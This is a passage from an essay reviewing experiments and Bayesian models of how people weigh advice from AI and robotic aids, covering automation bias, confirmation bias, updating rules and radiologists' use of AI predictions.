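The drone experiments fit this reply better than their title suggests. When two independent sources disagree and neither answer was more likely to begin with, the more accurate source is more likely to be right. A participant who was right 72% of the time should therefore have changed her answer if she thought the robot was more than 72% accurate. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves changed their answers to match it more often. Participants also seem to have considered how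 bad each mistake would be. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, as they should be if killing a civilian is the worse mistake.

Participants were wrong to think so highly of the robot, but they had little chance to discover this. Holbrook and colleagues think people might have inferred that a robot that disagreed half of the time was faulty. But someone who is right 72% of the time would agree with even an 85% accurate robot on only about 65% of trials, or roughly eight out of twelve, if their errors were independent. Six agreements out of twelve are less than twice as likely with a random robot as with that one. This argument does not explain why people thought so well of the robot in the first place, when it had told them only that it could process images and could make mistakes.

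In the main simulated-fire experiment, participants had some reason to follow the robot. Smoke filled the hallway they had entered through, and a robot built for emergencies might well know of another exit. Its poor guidance to the conference room should have lowered their opinion of it, but perhaps not enough to send them into smoke. These reasons don't explain the behaviour of the participants whom the robot directed to a dark room blocked by furniture. They could see that its advice was bad, and they had a safe way out that they had used earlier. Unless they thought the fire was fake, their behaviour is the closest example here of automation bias in the strict sense, though the group was very small.

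Experience with AI seems to affect how readily people defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A Bayesian explanation could be that people weigh the advice by how accurate they think AI is, and a little knowledge leads them to overestimate its accuracy. It could equally be that novices ignore the machine, people with some knowledge follow it and only experts weigh its advice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need each person's estimate of the AI's accuracy as well as their decision. They would also have to assign experience with AI at random, because people who already have it may differ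 in other ways.

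## Whether agreement is evidence that the machine is reliable or only confirms the operator's view

A soldier who can see the street may trust the robot simply because it agrees with her. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits an existing belief and discount information that does not. But agreement can also be evidence that the robot works. If she has good reason to think the street is safe, she has some reason to doubt a robot that classifies it as dangerous.

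The Bayesian account so far takes the operator's opinion of the machine as given. Philosophers who study testimony have extended it to cases where a person must judge a report and its source at the same time.

### How a report changes belief in its source

In their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann proposed one of the most prominent models of source reliability, which they applied to scientific instruments as well as witnesses. As Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability*, the model allows only two kinds of source, reliable ones that always report the truth and unreliable ones that answer at random.

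Let r be the soldier's belief that the robot is reliable, h the probability of a threat judging by the street alone, and a the probability that an unreliable robot says "threat". A "threat" report can come about in two ways. Either the robot is reliable and there is a threat, which has a probability of rh, or the robot is unreliable and happens to say "threat", which has a probability of (1 − r)a. Her new belief that the robot is reliable is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

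new r = rh / [rh + (1 − r)a]

The first probability is a simple product because the model assumes that whether the robot is reliable does not depend on the state of the street. The table shows the results after a "threat" report if r is 0.8 and a is 0.5.

| Street | Prior probability of a threat (h) | New belief that the robot is reliable | New probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
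| Run-down | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Derelict | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In the tidy street, the report makes the soldier trust the robot less and worry more about the street. Both changes are reasonable, because a surprising report is some evidence that the robot is unreliable and some evidence that the street is dangerous.

Under the formula, a "threat" report raises trust in the robot only if h is greater than a, meaning that a reliable robot is more likely than an unreliable one to report "threat". Suppose that unreliable robots of this type report "threat" 90% of the time. A "threat" report in the derelict street then leaves the soldier's belief that the robot is reliable at 0.80, even though the report agrees with everything she can see. In the run-down street, where the cues favour neither answer, a "threat" report lowers her belief to 0.69 and a "safe" report raises it to 0.95. Agreement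 is therefore evidence of reliability only if an unreliable machine would have agreed less often.

A contradiction also changes r more than a match does. With a back of 0.5, a "safe" report in the tidy street raises r from 0.80 to 0.88, while a "threat" report lowers it to 0.44. The soldier gave a "safe" report a probability of 0.82, so she learns little from seeing one.

The model assumes that a robot is either perfect or random, though no real robot is either. Merdes and colleagues note that Bovens and Hartmann defend this assumption as a simple picture that someone might form of an unfamiliar source, and that uncertainty between the two extremes can represent partial reliability. If a soldier thinks the probability that the robot is perfect, r, is 0.8, he or she expects it to be right 90% of the time. One drawback of the model is that a single proven error reduces r to zero, which resembles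 the all-or-none thinking about machines that the convoy researchers measured with a questionnaire.

Olsson's 2011 model avoids this by spreading belief over every level of accuracy, from always right to always wrong. In a simplified version, the soldier thinks the robot is equally likely to be 60% or 90% accurate. After a "threat" report in the tidy street, the probability that the robot is 90% accurate falls from 0.50 to 0.30. After a "safe" report, it rises to 0.59. The changes are smaller but go in the same direction.

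Small changes add up over a patrol. The convoy robot matched the cues in fourteen of the sixteen scenes where they were clear. If the probability of a threat given the cues was 0.10 or 0.90 in those scenes, and a is 0.5, each match multiplies the odds that the robot is reliable by 1.8 and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2. Together, the sixteen scenes multiply the odds by about 150. A participant who started with an r of 0.80 should have ended above 0.99, even without learning whether the robot had been right.

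Gentzkow and Shapiro found a parallel result for news in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality will rationally think better of it when its reports fit what they already believed. Newspapers that want a good reputation therefore have an incentive to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, though less so when readers are likely to find out the truth. The maker of a threat detector could have the same incentive, because operators who cannot check a machine's decisions will prefer one that tells them what they expect.

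### When the operator is wrong about the street

This way of judging a machine is only as accurate as the operator's own beliefs. Suppose the soldier thinks that 10% of tidy streets hold a threat, but the true figure is 50%. Over the next ten tidy streets, a perfect robot would report a threat in about five. By the formula, her belief that it is reliable would fall from 0.80 to 0.02. If a useless robot matched her mistaken estimate by reporting "safe" in nine of the ten streets, regardless of what was there, her belief would rise to 0.99. Applying Bayes' rule correctly would therefore lead her to trust the useless robot over the perfect one.

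Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare agents that judge a source by known outcomes with agents that judge it by how well its reports fit their expectations. In one set of simulations, an agent received ten reports from the same source about a single claim and revised its belief in both the claim and the source after each report. The researchers then compared its final beliefs with the truth.

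Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a published version of the simulation code, reports that judging a source by one's expectations "fails systematically under uncharitable conditions" but can do better than a fixed guess about the source's reliability if one's background knowledge is accurate enough. In a later paper, Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither Olsson's model nor Bovens and Hartmann's shows how someone with poor initial beliefs and an unknown source could use one to correct the other.

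The simulated agents heard repeated reports about the same claim and updated after each one as though it were unrelated to the last, so their conclusions depended on the order of the reports. But the soldier faces a new question at each street, so she can safely update her belief about the robot one street at a time, if her estimates for the streets are right.

She could also question those estimates. The example assumes her figure of 10% is certain, so every surprise counts against the robot. Five "threat" reports in ten tidy streets might mean that the robot is broken, or that tidy streets are more dangerous than she thought. A soldier who allowed for both possibilities would lose less trust in a good robot, but she still couldn't tell which was right without searching some of the streets.

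### When agreement counts twice

Since good reasoning also produces a congruence effect, researchers can show confirmation bias only by finding that agreement affects people more than it should.

Bovens and Hartmann's model suggests one way an operator could show a congruence effect that is in the right direction but much too large. After the "threat" report in the tidy street, the soldier's confidence that the robot is reliable drops from 0.80 to 0.44. She should use the lower figure in the next street. If she also uses it to reconsider the report that lowered it, she counts the same surprise twice and puts the probability of a threat at 0.22 instead of 0.50. The mistake hardly matters for a matching report, where she would put the probability of a threat at 0.993 instead of 0.988.

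The earlier test that adds the log-odds for "threat" and "safe" reports would reveal this error. With these figures, the sum should be 4.39 at every level of danger. For someone who counts the surprise twice, it would be 4.39 in the run-down street but 3.69 in the tidy and derelict ones.

### Police officers and psychologists

Two experiments with professionals found the congruence effect and attributed it to confirmation bias. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) describe giving 124 Dutch police officers up to three written cases in 2021, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places where the officer could help seal off the area. Officers had said in earlier interviews that cash-machine robbers almost always flee by fast car on a motorway, so a recommendation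 to wait near the motorway matched professional judgement and a recommendation to wait at the other place conflicted with it. Each case had four versions, two of which also explained the recommendation.

The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages over 294 completed cases.

| | Recommendation matched | Recommendation conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.26 | 4.73 |
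| Explanation | 5.25 | 4.98 |

Trust was about 0.38 points higher, roughly a third of a standard deviation, when the recommendation matched the officers' judgement. Explanations had no significant effect. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that officers followed a recommendation by about 28%, though this estimate was imprecise.

The ratings do not fully support Selten and colleagues' claim that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already think. Conflicting recommendations still received an average rating of about 4.9, well above the middle of the scale. Agreement also had a much smaller effect than in the convoy experiment, perhaps because the officers did not see much conflict. When asked how well each recommendation fitted their professional judgement, they rated confirming and conflicting recommendations only moderately far apart.

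The officers may also have been right, if robbers do usually take the motorway. As with the convoy ratings, we can't tell bias from good sense without knowing how sure people were beforehand. The police experiment originally had another group that received no recommendation. Its choices might have given some indication of how sure officers were without the machine's advice, but the researchers left the group out because it could not test their hypotheses.

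Among officers given no explanation, those who received matching advice also reported slightly more trust in technology generally than those who received conflicting advice. The researchers suggest that the advice may have caused this difference. If so, agreement raised trust in machines as well as in the decision, as the reliability formula predicts. But if the groups' trust in technology already differed before the advice, that may have inflated the congruence effect among these officers.

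Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found the same pattern in mental healthcare. They gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases and assessments from a mock AI system. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnosis.

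The Bayesian account predicts this difference between experts and novices if the experts really knew more. With r at 0.8, a report that the operator thought 30% likely to be true lowers her trust in the machine to 0.71, and one she thought 10% likely lowers it to 0.44. Someone with better grounds for her opinion should be harder to persuade and quicker to suspect the machine. If the self-declared experts were no more accurate than the others, their extra scepticism was overconfidence. Interpreting the comparison therefore requires a measure of how accurate their diagnoses were, and claimed expertise is not one.

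### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts predict the congruence effect, so replicating it in another profession would not show which account is right. Their predictions differ more on when agreement should lose its effect.

| Situation | Agreement works as evidence | Agreement works as reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own cues are weak | It should count for little | It may still raise trust |
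| The machine merely echoes the operator | It should count for nothing | It should still raise trust |
| The operator learns the outcomes | It should count for little | It should still raise trust |

Weak cues make the least decisive test, because an operator who wants reassurance may also care less about agreement when she has no firm opinion. There is some evidence that people use agreement to judge sources. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as a sign that ordinary people revise their beliefs about a claim and its source together, at least in simple written scenarios.

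### Agreement before and after people learn a machine's accuracy

The most direct evidence about machines comes from three experiments in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). Online workers in the United States read about people at real speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw one from a machine-learning model and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the model's predictions to control how often it agreed with people.

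The first experiment had 301 participants. They began with 20 cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly made the same prediction. The model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but was right on 70% of them in every group. Participants received no information about its accuracy. They then did 10 harder cases, on which the model made the same predictions for every group.

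Participants who had seen more agreement were more likely to switch to the model's answer when it differed from their own. The difference between the highest and lowest agreement groups was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. Reliance rose with agreement whether the model's later predictions were right or wrong. People in the high-agreement group also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

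These people were mistaken, since all three models were equally accurate. But they had no way to know this, and agreement was a sensible clue. The majority's predictions were right in 14 of the first 20 cases, so confident people could reasonably expect a good model to agree with them fairly often. Agreement usually goes with accuracy, but Lu and Yin had deliberately designed the models so that it did not. The result shows that people use agreement to judge a machine, but both accounts predict this, so it doesn't favor either.

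In the second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The researchers also varied whether it had agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of those cases. The model's accuracy now affected how often people switched to its answers, while its earlier agreement with them had no detectable overall effect. This fits the Bayesian account, in which people who know the model's record should rely on it instead of guessing accuracy from agreement.

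Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had seen less agreement seemed to rely on it more, although this difference was not significant by itself. Lu and Yin suggest that these people began to doubt their own ability. That doubt would be justified, because if two judges make independent errors and one is right 80% of the time, they will agree on half of the cases only if the other is right about half of the time. A person who agrees with the model that rarely should therefore follow it.

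The participants' ratings fit the Bayesian account less well. People who learned that the model was 80% accurate still rated it more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more often. Agreement should not have mattered much once they knew the accuracy, so they may have valued it for more than the evidence it provided. Agreement did not raise ratings among people who learned that the model was only 50% accurate.

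Participants in this experiment learned a single figure for all 20 cases. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) instead showed some people the outcome of every case. Their 493 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their answer. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, and the researchers made the algorithm agree with each person on one, five or nine of them by switching between two real algorithms that were equally accurate overall.

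Among people who never saw the outcomes, the five-agreement group switched to the algorithm's answer slightly more often in later cases than the one-agreement group. This difference was weak, and nine agreements brought no further increase. Among people who did see the outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on reliance, which again suggests that agreement matters less when better evidence is available. However, the experiment divided its participants among 18 conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and agreement had little effect even among people who never saw the outcomes.

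Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose measuring miscalibrated trust by the rewards a team loses when it follows the wrong opinion. This measure could show whether an operator's use of agreement had helped or harmed her, but only after the outcomes were known. It would therefore be unavailable when operators have little evidence except agreement.

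### Agreement when the operator is unsure

The hard cases in the arrest study also show how agreement affects reliance when a person's own evidence is weak. Participants were right on only 45% of these cases, compared with 73% of the easy ones. Agreement with someone who is guessing is no evidence that a machine is reliable, so the small effect of agreement on reliance is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts.

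Agreement did affect how people rated their own predictive ability. Without feedback, those who had agreed with the algorithm on five hard cases rated themselves 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had agreed on one. This agreement was not evidence of their ability, because Fogliato and colleagues had picked whichever algorithm would produce it. But participants could reasonably take it as a sign that they were doing well, because the researchers had told everyone that the algorithm was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often arrests actually occurred.

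When a machine agrees with an operator, the operator may become surer of a wrong answer without trusting the machine more. In a doctoral thesis on doctors who work with AI, Rosenbacke (2025) uses "false confirmation" for errors in which the AI falsely supports a mistaken clinician. These errors are hard to catch because people are unlikely to investigate a case where the clinician and the AI agree.

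Lu and Yin's third experiment varied people's confidence directly. In the first part, the model agreed with most people on eight cases and disagreed on four. The researchers chose six of the agreements and all four disagreements from cases on which people usually felt either sure or unsure. If people treated agreement as evidence of reliability, they should have relied most on a model that agreed when they were sure and disagreed only when they were unsure.

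When a model agreed with people mainly on cases they were sure about, they relied on it less if it also disagreed with them on such cases. When it agreed mainly on cases they were unsure about, how sure they were when it disagreed made no significant difference to their reliance. The prediction that people always rely less on a model that disagrees with them when they are sure therefore failed.

Their estimates of accuracy help to explain this. On average, people rated the model as more accurate if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt sure, and less accurate if it had disagreed on such cases, as the Bayesian account predicts. But people who had seen more cases that felt easy also rated their own accuracy higher. Whether to follow a machine depends on how accurate it is compared with oneself, and the difference between the two estimates followed much the same pattern as reliance.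 People may therefore have learned about the machine roughly as they should, even though their reliance did not clearly show it.

The amount of agreement differed between the groups, so Lu and Yin kept only the 308 people, out of 402, who had agreed with the model on at most eight cases. This weakens the analysis, because selecting people by what happened during the experiment can undo the benefits of random assignment.

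### A machine that echoes the operator

None of these experiments tested a machine that merely echoes the operator. This would be the clearest test of the three, because such a machine's agreement can reassure people but gives them no new evidence. For example, a robot might class streets as threatening only because they have broken windows. The soldier can already see the windows, so the robot's report should not change her estimate of the danger or her opinion of the robot.

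Real machines may partly reproduce their operators' views by accident. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes how AI systems become biased towards the more common answer when their training data contain few examples of the rarer one. An operator screening bags who knows that most are harmless has a similar bias. The operator and the machine may then agree on most bags, including some that contain a bomb, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems because their errors are not independent.

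If an operator suspects that a machine may only be repeating the cues she can already see, perfect agreement should eventually lower her trust in it. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 0.80 probability that a robot is perfectly reliable and a 0.20 probability that it just repeats the cues on the street. If the cues are right 90% of the time, a reliable robot will contradict them on about one street in ten. After 20 streets with no contradiction, her belief that the robot is reliable should fall to 0.33. If she had instead suspected that it answered at random, the same 20 matches would have made her almost certain that it was reliable.

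To test whether people treat agreement as evidence, researchers could show two groups the same robot agreeing with them in the same streets. One group would learn that the robot uses a chemical sensor, and the other that it predicts what most people would say after looking at the street. Agreement should raise trust only in the first group if people treat it as evidence, and in both if they simply like having their view confirmed. The researchers would have to ask participants how likely the robot was to be right about something they could not see, because even a robot that only predicts people's answers is usually right in streets where people judge well.

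## How far operators move when the machine contradicts them

Researchers can measure how far a machine's report changes an operator's judgment by asking her to estimate the chance of a threat before and after she reads it. These estimates test the rival accounts better than trust ratings do, because each account implies a different pattern of change and because researchers can compare a probability, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5, with the one that Bayes' rule gives.

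The table shows how far a "threat" report from the 85% accurate machine should move a Bayesian soldier.

| Probability of a threat before the report | After the report | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

When the machine contradicts an operator, the shift in the operator's estimate of danger is largest if the initial estimate is about 0.30 and small if the operator was nearly certain either way. A soldier who starts at 0.02 should still think the street is probably safe after the machine contradicts that judgment.

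Soldiers who use the shortcuts would move differently. A soldier who always follows the machine and adopts its accuracy as her own confidence would jump from 0.02 to 0.85. She would therefore move furthest when she had been most certain that the machine was wrong. A soldier who ignores the machine would not move at all. One who only wants reassurance can be expected to resist contradiction, especially when she feels certain.

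### Judging ages with an AI assistant

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how far 377 adults in the United States revised their estimates in response to an AI. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. The participant then saw the AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise the estimate. A bonus payment rewarded honest estimates, but participants never learned the true ages. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the recommendation.

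The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. Half of the participants were told this, along with more detailed accuracy figures, and the other half were told nothing about its accuracy. (The paper's text describes the detailed figures as hit rates, but a screenshot in its appendix shows predictive values.) The information made almost no difference to how far people shifted their judgments, perhaps because it added little to what they had already assumed. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed group at 67%.

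Participants left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. When they changed it, they nearly always moved towards the recommendation. The average movement depended heavily on their starting estimate. Among estimates of 0.10 or less, a recommendation of "Over 21" raised the average from 0.025 to 0.318. Among estimates of 0.90 or more, "Under 21" lowered it from 0.976 to 0.776. People who started within 0.10 of 0.50 moved only about 0.08 when the AI contradicted them, and people with extreme estimates moved less than 0.01 when it agreed.

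This is almost the reverse of what Bayes' rule requires. An "Over 21" recommendation was 2.75 times as likely for a person over 21 as for one under 21. If participants had used that ratio and treated the recommendation as independent of what they saw, the average of 0.025 would have risen by at most 0.04, and an estimate of 0.45 would have risen by 0.24. They moved about seven times as far as they should have when they were almost certain, and a third as far when they were unsure.

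Confident participants moved further toward the AI's judgment than unsure ones did, which also counts against the simplest version of confirmation bias, in which people dismiss whatever contradicts a firm belief. But the average movement of 0.29 may not be typical, since a minority may have switched to the AI's judgment while most stayed where they were.

Participants may also have been less sure than their extreme estimates suggested. Their first estimates fell on the correct side of 0.5 only 61.8% of the time, yet 14% of those estimates were 0.96 or above. Someone who carelessly put the slider near zero might look again when contradicted and realise that she was never that sure. Her large movement would then partly correct an exaggerated first estimate. Kovach and colleagues include such second thoughts among several possible explanations, which their experiment cannot separate.

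### Three rules for changing one's mind

Kovach and colleagues fitted three rules to the estimates. The quasi-Bayesian rule keeps the form of Bayes' rule but lets people give the wrong weight to the prior as well as to the machine:

log posterior odds = α + β₂ × log prior odds + β₁ × log likelihood ratio

The odds are the odds of being over 21, and α is a general leaning towards answering "over 21". A true Bayesian has an α of zero and gives both terms a weight of 1. The fitted weights were 0.78 for the prior and 0.51 for the recommendation, with an α of 0.14.

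Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed the contraction rule in 2024. Under this rule, each recommendation stands for one typical probability, and people move their own estimate a fixed share of the way towards it. The fitted typical probability for "Over 21" was 0.85, and people moved 30% of the way. For "Under 21" it was 0.14, and they moved 23% of the way.

Weighted inertial updating comes from Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*. It treats the recommendation as a limit on what one may believe. "More likely over 21" rules out any probability below 0.5. A person whose prior already satisfies this has no reason to change it. A person whose prior does not finds the nearest belief that does, which is 0.5, and settles somewhere between that and her prior:

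posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × 0.5

The fitted w was 0.44. Suppose a soldier with this w thinks the probability of a threat is 0.10, and the robot reports "threat". Her new belief is 0.44 × 0.10 + 0.56 × 0.5, or 0.32, regardless of the robot's accuracy. If she had started at 0.02, she would have reached 0.29, which is almost the same. If she had started at 0.90, she would have stayed there, although Bayes' rule would take her to 0.98.

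In a more flexible version, which Kovach and colleagues call subjective, people may read more into the words. The fitted thresholds were 0.68 for "Over 21" and 0.41 for "Under 21", and w was 0.59.

The next table compares the rules after an "Over 21" recommendation. The predictions are for single priors of 0.025, 0.45 and 0.95, while the observed figures are averages over priors up to 0.10, from 0.40 to 0.50, and of 0.90 or higher. The last column gives what economists call completeness, a scale on which never moving from the prior scores 0% and the best possible prediction from the prior and the recommendation scores 100%.

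| | Adjustable numbers | From 0.025 | From 0.45 | From 0.95 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.01 | |
| Bayes' rule, AI's actual rates | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.03 | |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 3 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 42.0% |
| Contraction | 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 90.9% |
| Inertial | 1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 91.4% |
| Subjective inertial | 3 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 95.3% |

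The quasi-Bayesian rule fits poorly whatever weights are chosen, because it multiplies odds, and odds near zero stay near zero when multiplied by any moderate number. The contraction rule fits much better, but it implies that people who are already very sure become less sure when the machine agrees with them. The inertial rule has neither problem and matches the contraction rule's accuracy with one adjustable number instead of four. The contraction rule also fits artificial data far more easily, so its fit to the real data is weaker evidence for it.

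Plain Bayes' rule predicted these participants less accurately than any other rule, with an average squared error of 0.055 on data held back for testing. Assuming that participants ignored the AI completely and never moved would have been more accurate, with an error of about 0.046, as implied by the errors of the other rules.

Fitting each person separately shows that participants differed. About 8.5% never changed an estimate, and another 80% changed theirs less than half of the time. In a direct comparison, the subjective inertial rule described 62% of participants best and the quasi-Bayesian rule 38%. This second group responded more like Bayesians, though with the wrong weights. A curve averaged over everyone therefore describes neither group very well.

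Participants who rated the AI ten percentage points more accurate gave its recommendation a fitted weight about 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who were ten points more confident in their own first estimates gave it about 0.03 less. Both differences would be expected if attitudes work through beliefs about who is more likely to be right. Kovach and colleagues also replotted data from a 2022 study in which laypeople received the same advice labeled "human" or "AI", and participants moved their estimates by similar amounts under both labels.

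### Why people sometimes reverse their judgement

Under the inertial rule with its threshold at 0.5, an operator who gives any weight to her prior can never change her answer, because a weighted average of 0.5 and a prior below 0.5 is also below 0.5. Yet in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, most participants changed their answer when a robot disagreed.

People changed sides in the age experiment too. The share of estimates on the correct side of 0.5 rose from 61.8% before the recommendation to 66.2% after it, which could hardly have happened if everyone had stopped before reaching 0.5. The strict inertial rule therefore describes the average amount of movement well but does not account for these changes of side.

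In the subjective version, some people can reverse their judgment. With the fitted numbers, a person at 0.40 who reads "Over 21" moves to 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.68, or 0.51. Anyone who starts between about 0.38 and 0.50 would cross 0.50 in this way, as would anyone between 0.50 and 0.56 who reads "Under 21". This is consistent with the drone experiments, in which the people who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with. But those participants did not state probabilities, so we don't know how many of them started close enough to 0.50.

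How often people change sides could distinguish the accounts more clearly than averages do. A Bayesian who knew the AI's actual rates would change sides after "Over 21" from any prior above 0.27, and after "Under 21" from any prior below 0.80. If people with a prior of 0.70 seldom changed sides after "Under 21" but people with a prior of 0.55 often did, that would favour the inertial rule.

### What counts as Bayesian when accuracy is unknown

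Half of the participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, and the other half knew only its average over all the photographs. To apply Bayes' rule, participants would need to know how likely the recommendation was for the particular face they were judging. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that if participants may believe anything about that likelihood, almost any movement is consistent with Bayes' rule.

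The observed averages illustrate the difficulty. A person who moves from 0.025 to 0.318 is treating the AI's recommendation as about 18 times more likely to occur if it is true than if it is false. For a person who moves from 0.45 to 0.53, the ratio is only 1.4. A consistent Bayesian could make both moves if she thought the AI was excellent with faces she found easy and little better than chance with faces she found hard. This belief is plausible because a face that is easy for a person is often easy for a machine.

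Kovach and colleagues estimated how the AI's recommendations actually varied with participants' first estimates and applied Bayes' rule with those rates. This reduced the error only from 0.055 to 0.053, so the actual variation does not explain the results. Participants may still have held mistaken beliefs about how the recommendations varied, but the researchers did not ask them.

Under Bayes' rule, a prior of exactly zero must stay at zero whatever a person believes about the machine, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Kovach and colleagues argue that the large movements from extreme priors conflict with this. A person who drags a slider to 0% may mean "very unlikely", which weakens their argument. But the ranking of the three rules stayed the same when the researchers allowed for less extreme beliefs behind such answers in the quasi-Bayesian rule.

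Kovach and colleagues do not claim that people consciously follow an inertial rule. Some of the apparent inertia may be a sensible way to save effort, since leaving the slider alone takes no effort and moving it gains people very little when the AI confirms a strong belief. Saving effort does not explain why people who were unsure moved so little, because they had much more to gain.

### Radiologists with an AI's probability

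The most detailed evidence from experts comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The researchers have since revised the paper several times, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests.

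The AI, a research model from 2019, gave a probability for each condition. The researchers varied whether radiologists could see its prediction and the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used, independently of each other. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI, either weeks apart or one after the other, so the researchers could measure how much its prediction changed their assessments. They judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

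The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw its prediction moved about 18% of the way towards it, but did not become more accurate on average. The prediction helped when the radiologist was unsure or the AI was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

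Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule much like the quasi-Bayesian one. In the version that fitted best, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. If a soldier at 0.50 gave the 85% accurate robot that weight, a "threat" report would move the soldier to 0.61 instead of 0.85. In the other versions the weight on the AI was between 0.25 and 0.53, so the finding that radiologists underweighted it does not depend on which version is used. It also agrees with the experiment by Bartlett and McCarley in which people gave an aid about half its proper weight.

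Radiologists do not always underweight a machine's advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an audit of AI agents, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers held up better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This does not prove that the readers gave the AI too much weight, because planted errors would also mislead readers who gave a normally reliable machine the right weight. But so large a fall seems very unlikely if they gave the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserved. The form of the advice may matter, because adopting a ready-made category is easier than combining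 two probabilities.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why its predictions sometimes did harm. A person who underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If she changes her decision, she changes it to the one a Bayesian would have made. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for their model when people give their own evidence its full weight. They conclude that radiologists must also have been making a different kind of mistake.

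The mistake concerns conditional independence. Two sources are conditionally independent when, once you know the true state, one source's report doesn't help you predict the other's. Multiplying the prior odds by the machine's ordinary likelihood ratio is correct only in that case.

Suppose the soldier in a derelict street has set her prior at 0.90 because of the boarded windows and smoke. The robot then reports "threat". If it used only the windows and smoke, it would have reported "threat" in this street whether or not there was a bomb, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 0.90. The usual calculation would move her to 0.98, but that would count the same evidence twice.

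In practice, the overlap is usually partial, and it affects agreement and contradiction differently. For example, a robot might repeat what the visible cues suggest half of the time and otherwise use a separate sensor that is 85% accurate. In the derelict street, it reports "threat" 92.5% of the time when there is one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85) and 57.5% of the time when there is not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15). The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so the soldier's estimate of the probability of a threat should rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

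If the same robot reports "safe", it cannot have been repeating the cues, so the report must have come from the sensor. The operator should therefore apply the full ratio of 5.67, which lowers the probability of a threat to 0.61. An operator who suspects that a machine shares her evidence is right to give little weight to its agreement but take its contradictions seriously. This may partly explain why participants in the age experiment hardly moved when the AI agreed with them. The AI used the same photograph and agreed with them on 62.5% of estimates, compared with about 56% if their errors had been independent. But the argument does not justify moving so little from near-even priors.

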